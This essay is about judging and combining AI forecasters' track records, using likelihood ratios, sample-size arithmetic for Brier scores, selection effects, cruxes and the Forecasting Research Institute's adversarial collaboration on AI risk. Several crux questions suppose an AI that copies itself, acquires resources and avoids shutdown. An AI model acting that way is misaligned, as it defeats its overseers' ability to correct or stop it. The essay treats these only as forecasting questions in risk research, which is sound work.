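An outcome favours the forecaster who gave it the higher probability, by the ratio of the two probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of olympiad gold by July 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI won gold, so the experts gained a factor of 8.6 / 2.3, or about 3.7. To use this factor, we multiply it by the odds we held beforehand:

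new odds = old odds × (experts' probability / superforecasters' probability)

A reader who had no preference between the groups started with odds of 1 to 1 and should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, a probability of 79%. A reader who trusted the superforecasters three times as much because of their earlier record should favour the experts only slightly, at 55%. The logarithm of the 3.7 ratio is the difference between the two groups' log scores, so comparing total log scores over many questions is the same calculation.

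Choosing the forecast of the group with the better track record treats one group as right and the other as wrong, when both may be wrong. It is safer to blend the two forecasts and use the track records to set the weights. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. With equal weights the blend is 5%, and with 79% of the weight on the experts and 21% on the superforecasters it is 7.3%.

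When both forecasters think an event unlikely, the ratio changes much more if the event happens than if it doesn't. If AI had not won gold by July 2025, the superforecasters would have gained a factor of only 97.7 / 91.4, or 1.07. It would take about 20 independent questions like that, in which the event didn't happen, to cancel the experts' single gain of 3.7. Luck therefore matters a great deal. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that a harder set of problems could have kept AI from winning gold, which would have put the superforecasters slightly ahead.

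### Four results or one surprise?

The experts also gave higher probabilities to the three benchmark results, by factors of about 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU and 2.2 for QuALITY. These factors are rougher because it is unclear which range of scores each probability covered. Multiplying all four factors gives about 65, enough to move an undecided reader to 98% in favour of the experts.

Multiplying the four factors is correct only if the results were independent, meaning that news of one would not have changed either group's forecast for the others. That is implausible, since better language models raised all the scores. At the other extreme, a single surprise about language models could have guaranteed all four results. The four results would then be the same evidence repeated, and the right factor would be that of a single result, between about 2 and 4.

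The truth lies between the two. Each new result should count by the ratio of the probabilities that the groups would have given it after learning the earlier ones. Nobody collected those probabilities, so all the figures below except those for MATH are invented:

| Result | Superforecasters, knowing the results above | Experts, knowing the results above | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
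| MMLU | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| QuALITY | 50% | 65% | 1.3 |
| Olympiad gold | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |

These ratios multiply to about 10. The later results are weaker evidence because both groups would already have raised their forecasts after the earlier ones. They are still some evidence, because writing complete proofs at an olympiad takes more than choosing the right answer on MMLU. Organisers of future tournaments could ask forecasters directly how likely they think later results are, given earlier ones.

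The exact factor has only a modest effect on the blended forecast. The chance of Bostrom's affirmation is 7.0% with a factor of 3 and 8.9% with a factor of 65.

The choice of questions matters more. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, so the superforecasters must have done better on some of the others, such as those on climate technology. The 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress, so the four benchmark results may not be typical even of AI. Those results are a reason to have given the experts of 2022 more weight on AI benchmarks, but not on other subjects.

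### How many questions it takes

Average scores separate forecasters slowly. Suppose that two people answer the same questions and that one has a true average Brier score of 0.15 and the other 0.17. The difference between their scores varies a lot from question to question, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.2. After n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.2 / √n. For the true gap of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance, we need

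n = (2 × 0.2 / 0.02)² = 400

Even 400 questions would often fail to reveal the better forecaster. The observed gap would fall short of two standard errors about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. An 80% chance of detecting the gap takes about twice as many questions:

| True gap in average Brier score | Questions for the gap to equal two standard errors | Questions for an 80% chance of detecting it |
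|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64 | about 130 |
| 0.02 | 400 | about 810 |
| 0.01 | 1,600 | about 3,200 |

With the tournament's 38 questions, the gap would have to be about 0.065 to reach two standard errors, so a tie doesn't prove that the groups were equally skilled.

Comparing forecasters takes more questions when the questions are related. Suppose that AI questions come in groups of ten that depend on the same new models, and that the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3. Each group then provides only as much information as 2.7 independent questions, so the number of questions needed rises from 400 to about 1,480.

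Researchers can reach such numbers by using questions about the past. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues gave AI agents 1,417 questions whose answers were already known, and let them search only a fixed collection of 15 million documents. They report that the test can detect Brier score differences of 0.004. If 0.004 is two standard errors, the difference between two agents' scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.075 across questions, probably in part because all the agents had the same documents. Human forecasters can't be tested this way on famous AI results, because they remember what happened.

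Repeating a contest also makes it easier to tell which forecasters are better. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly contests between professional forecasters and the best forecasting bots. The professionals won each time, but in the last quarter of 2024 the bots' relative score was −8.9, with a 95% interval from −18.8 to 1, so someone who saw only that quarter could not have ruled out a tie. If we treat the four contests as independent measurements of the same gap, their weighted average is about −15, with an interval from −20 to −10, which excludes a tie.

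### Choosing the winner afterwards

Suppose 20 equally skilled people answer 100 questions, and luck typically moves each person's average Brier score by 0.02. On average, the top scorer will appear about 0.037 better than they really are, almost twice the gap in the previous example.

This weakness affects the well-known claim that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts with access to secret information. technicalities and Yagudin traced the claim to a study that compared the analysts' prediction market with the best of about 20 ways of combining other people's forecasts. The researchers had picked that method after seeing the results. They replied that several other methods were less than 2% behind, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole lead. But a plain average of the forecasts did notably worse than the analysts, and the study had no group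 made up only of superforecasters. The result is therefore better evidence for combining forecasts in a clever way than for relying on superforecasters.

People can also choose which questions to count after the results are known. A critic described Metaculus's yes-or-no forecasts about AI as "near chance". Metaculus replied that this was true only of a small subset of its questions, unless one treats a Brier score of 0.207 as equal to the 0.25 a coin flip would get. Naming the forecasters and the questions in advance prevents such selection.

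### Comparing people who answered different questions

Public forecasters choose their own questions, so their success rates are seldom comparable. For example, the "pace of progress" calculated for AI 2027 measures events against that scenario. It does not show whether AI 2027 did better than a sceptic who published no dates.

One remedy, as with skill scores, is to compare each forecast with a common standard for the same question. Suppose Anna averages 0.10 on questions where a prediction market scored 0.06, and Ben averages 0.20 on questions where the market scored 0.22. Anna has the better (lower) raw score, but she did worse than the market and Ben did better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a similar adjustment for ForecastBench. Where a market exists, its score indicates how hard the question was. For other questions,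 a statistical model estimates difficulty and each forecaster's ability together.

The model needs some overlap in the questions that forecasters answer. It can compare Anna and Ben if each answered some of the same questions as a third person, but not if one forecasts only benchmark scores, the other forecasts only employment, and nobody forecasts both. The dates of the forecasts also have to match.

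### Correcting the same bias twice

A group that has underestimated benchmark scores may have noticed and adjusted its next forecast, so raising that forecast by the size of the past error can overcorrect. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that some respondents had already allowed for rapid progress, for instance because AI companies were training their models specifically to do well on this benchmark. Adding ten points to correct for past underestimation would have raised the forecast to 98% and the error from about 7 points to about 17.

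In 2022, superforecasters expected less AI progress than experts did, but in 2026 they expected faster progress than experts did on long software tasks. Raising the superforecasters' new forecast because of their old errors would assume that they had learned nothing from them. A correction should be based on forecasts the group made after it knew about its earlier errors, and it should shrink towards zero when there are few such forecasts.

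### From benchmarks to jobs, revenue and catastrophe

A good record of forecasting benchmarks is evidence that someone will forecast other subjects well only if both kinds of forecast depend on the same skill or belief. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted several benchmark scores well, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue and greatly overestimated public concern about AI. Forecasts about jobs also depend on other factors, such as how quickly employers reorganise work.

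A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is even weaker evidence that someone can forecast catastrophe. Catastrophe depends on whether AI will have harmful goals and whether people will be able to stop it, and no one has a comparable record on either question. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' near-term accuracy had no clear relation to their estimates of long-term risk.

### Questions whose answers would change a forecast

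Forecasters who disagree about a distant event can look for questions, often called cruxes, that will resolve soon and whose answers bear on that event. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving judgments of existential risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They propose also testing how well forecasters predict each other's judgements, including judgements about which questions are informative.

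*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) measures how informative a question is by its "value of information". In the paper's example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her catastrophe forecast to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. These numbers are consistent because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is about 20%.

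With natural logarithms, Alice now expects a log score of −0.500 on the catastrophe question. Learning the answer in 2030 would improve this to about −0.490, and knowing for certain whether a catastrophe will happen would improve it to 0. The answer would therefore remove about 2% of her uncertainty, even though it would move her forecast by several percentage points either way.

A related measure, the "value of discrimination", estimates how much closer two people's forecasts would be once they learned the answer to a question. In an ideal case, Alice thinks catastrophe has a 1% chance and Bob thinks it has a 40% chance, but both would say 90% if AI caused an enormous economic boom by 2030, and less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about how likely the boom is, so they would agree almost completely once they knew whether it had happened.

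### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such questions in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

In this kind of project, called an adversarial collaboration, opponents help to design the test between them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's view and looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into 33 questions that took ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about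 an hour each.

Neither side changed its forecast much. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI rather than anything the sceptics had said. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe more broadly that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI.

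Some questions would be good tests of who forecasts better, while others would change what people believe about catastrophe. Few would do both. The table gives the median probabilities and the ratios they imply. The last column shows how much of the median participant's uncertainty about catastrophe the answer would remove:

| Outcome by about 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Factor gained by the concerned if yes | Factor gained by the sceptics if no | Uncertainty removed (concerned / sceptics) |
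|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 | 1.3 | 1.35% / 0.90% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6.7 | 1.2 | 2.43% / 0% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least a 5% chance | 30% | 5% | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.43% / 1.15% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% | 8.0 | 4.5 | 0% / 0% |
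| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0% / 0% |

The question about compulsory testing would separate the groups well whatever the answer, but it would not change the median participant's view of catastrophe in either group. Questions about AI's ability to write software or solve new mathematics problems were also weak cruxes. The sceptics gave the higher probability on both, 70% against 65% for software and 20% against 10% for mathematics, so people who think catastrophe very unlikely do not necessarily expect slow technical progress.

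For each side, the most informative question that resolves by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That is reasonable, because those people would presumably have seen new evidence. But the question doesn't help us find the evidence that would change the researchers' and superforecasters' minds.

The first question in the table was the best one for bringing the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that its answer would on average reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or about 5%. Sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would affect their views. If that happened, their median forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%, which is still far below the concerned group's.

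Sceptics can't expect their own forecasts to rise much without contradicting themselves. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can see at most a 10% chance of later raising that forecast to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The low expected convergence therefore partly reflects how confident the sceptics already were.

The estimates are also fragile. Participants answered nearly the same question about dangerous abilities twice, once in ten minutes and once in about an hour. The median concerned participant put the chance of a "yes" at 40% in the quick version and 25% in the longer one, and the forecast of catastrophe after a "no" was 12% in the quick version and 22.78% in the longer one. A "no" would therefore change the forecast substantially according to the first set of answers and hardly at all according to the second. Participants also considered each question separately,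 so the 5% does not measure how far several surprising answers together would close the gap. *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version of the work, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

Much of the disagreement was about what would happen after AI became powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the groups' median forecasts imply that the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. But the groups gave similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand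 years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

Some sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. Forecast results in 2030 can test that assumption over a few years, but the Forecasting Research Institute does not settle how much weight accuracy up to then should get in judging forecasts about 2100.

### The METR pilot on faster AI research

METR and the institute found a more useful question in a smaller survey, conducted around the release of GPT-5 in 2025. METR describes the survey, of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, as a pilot. Participants forecast whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that "effective compute" would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much computing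 power, and its new algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. They would have learned little from scores above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many already expected AI to reach that level by 2027.

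The 12-point gap closes only if AI succeeds at the month-long projects, so we can't compare this result directly with the adversarial collaboration's 5%, which averages over both outcomes. Suppose each group acts like one consistent person and gives AI a 20% chance of succeeding. If AI fails, the superforecasters should lower their 8% to 5.5%, while the experts should stay at about 19.9%. The gap would widen to 14.4 points, but its probability-weighted average over both outcomes would still be 12.

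The same holds for any question that both sides give the same probability of resolving yes. Each side's forecast, averaged over the possible answers, has to equal its forecast today, so the average gap between them can't shrink. A question can bring the two sides closer on average only if the answer would affect their forecasts and they disagree about its probability. The question about AI's ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown met both conditions, so it could be expected to close part of the gap.

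The pilot did not resolve the larger disagreement about AI's effects on society. It asked about events such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a higher risk of disasters as bad as COVID-19. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when asked to suppose that progress became three or even ten times as fast, which did not close the gap in percentage points. If 18% and 0.5% both doubled, the gap would grow from 17.5 points to 35.

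Only 18 people participated, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so these medians could easily change in a larger survey. The participants' reasons may be more useful. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to slow its effects. The two groups could therefore forecast how long it will take to build a power station or a factory after AI has sped up its design. Those forecasts could be checked well before global energy use has time to double.
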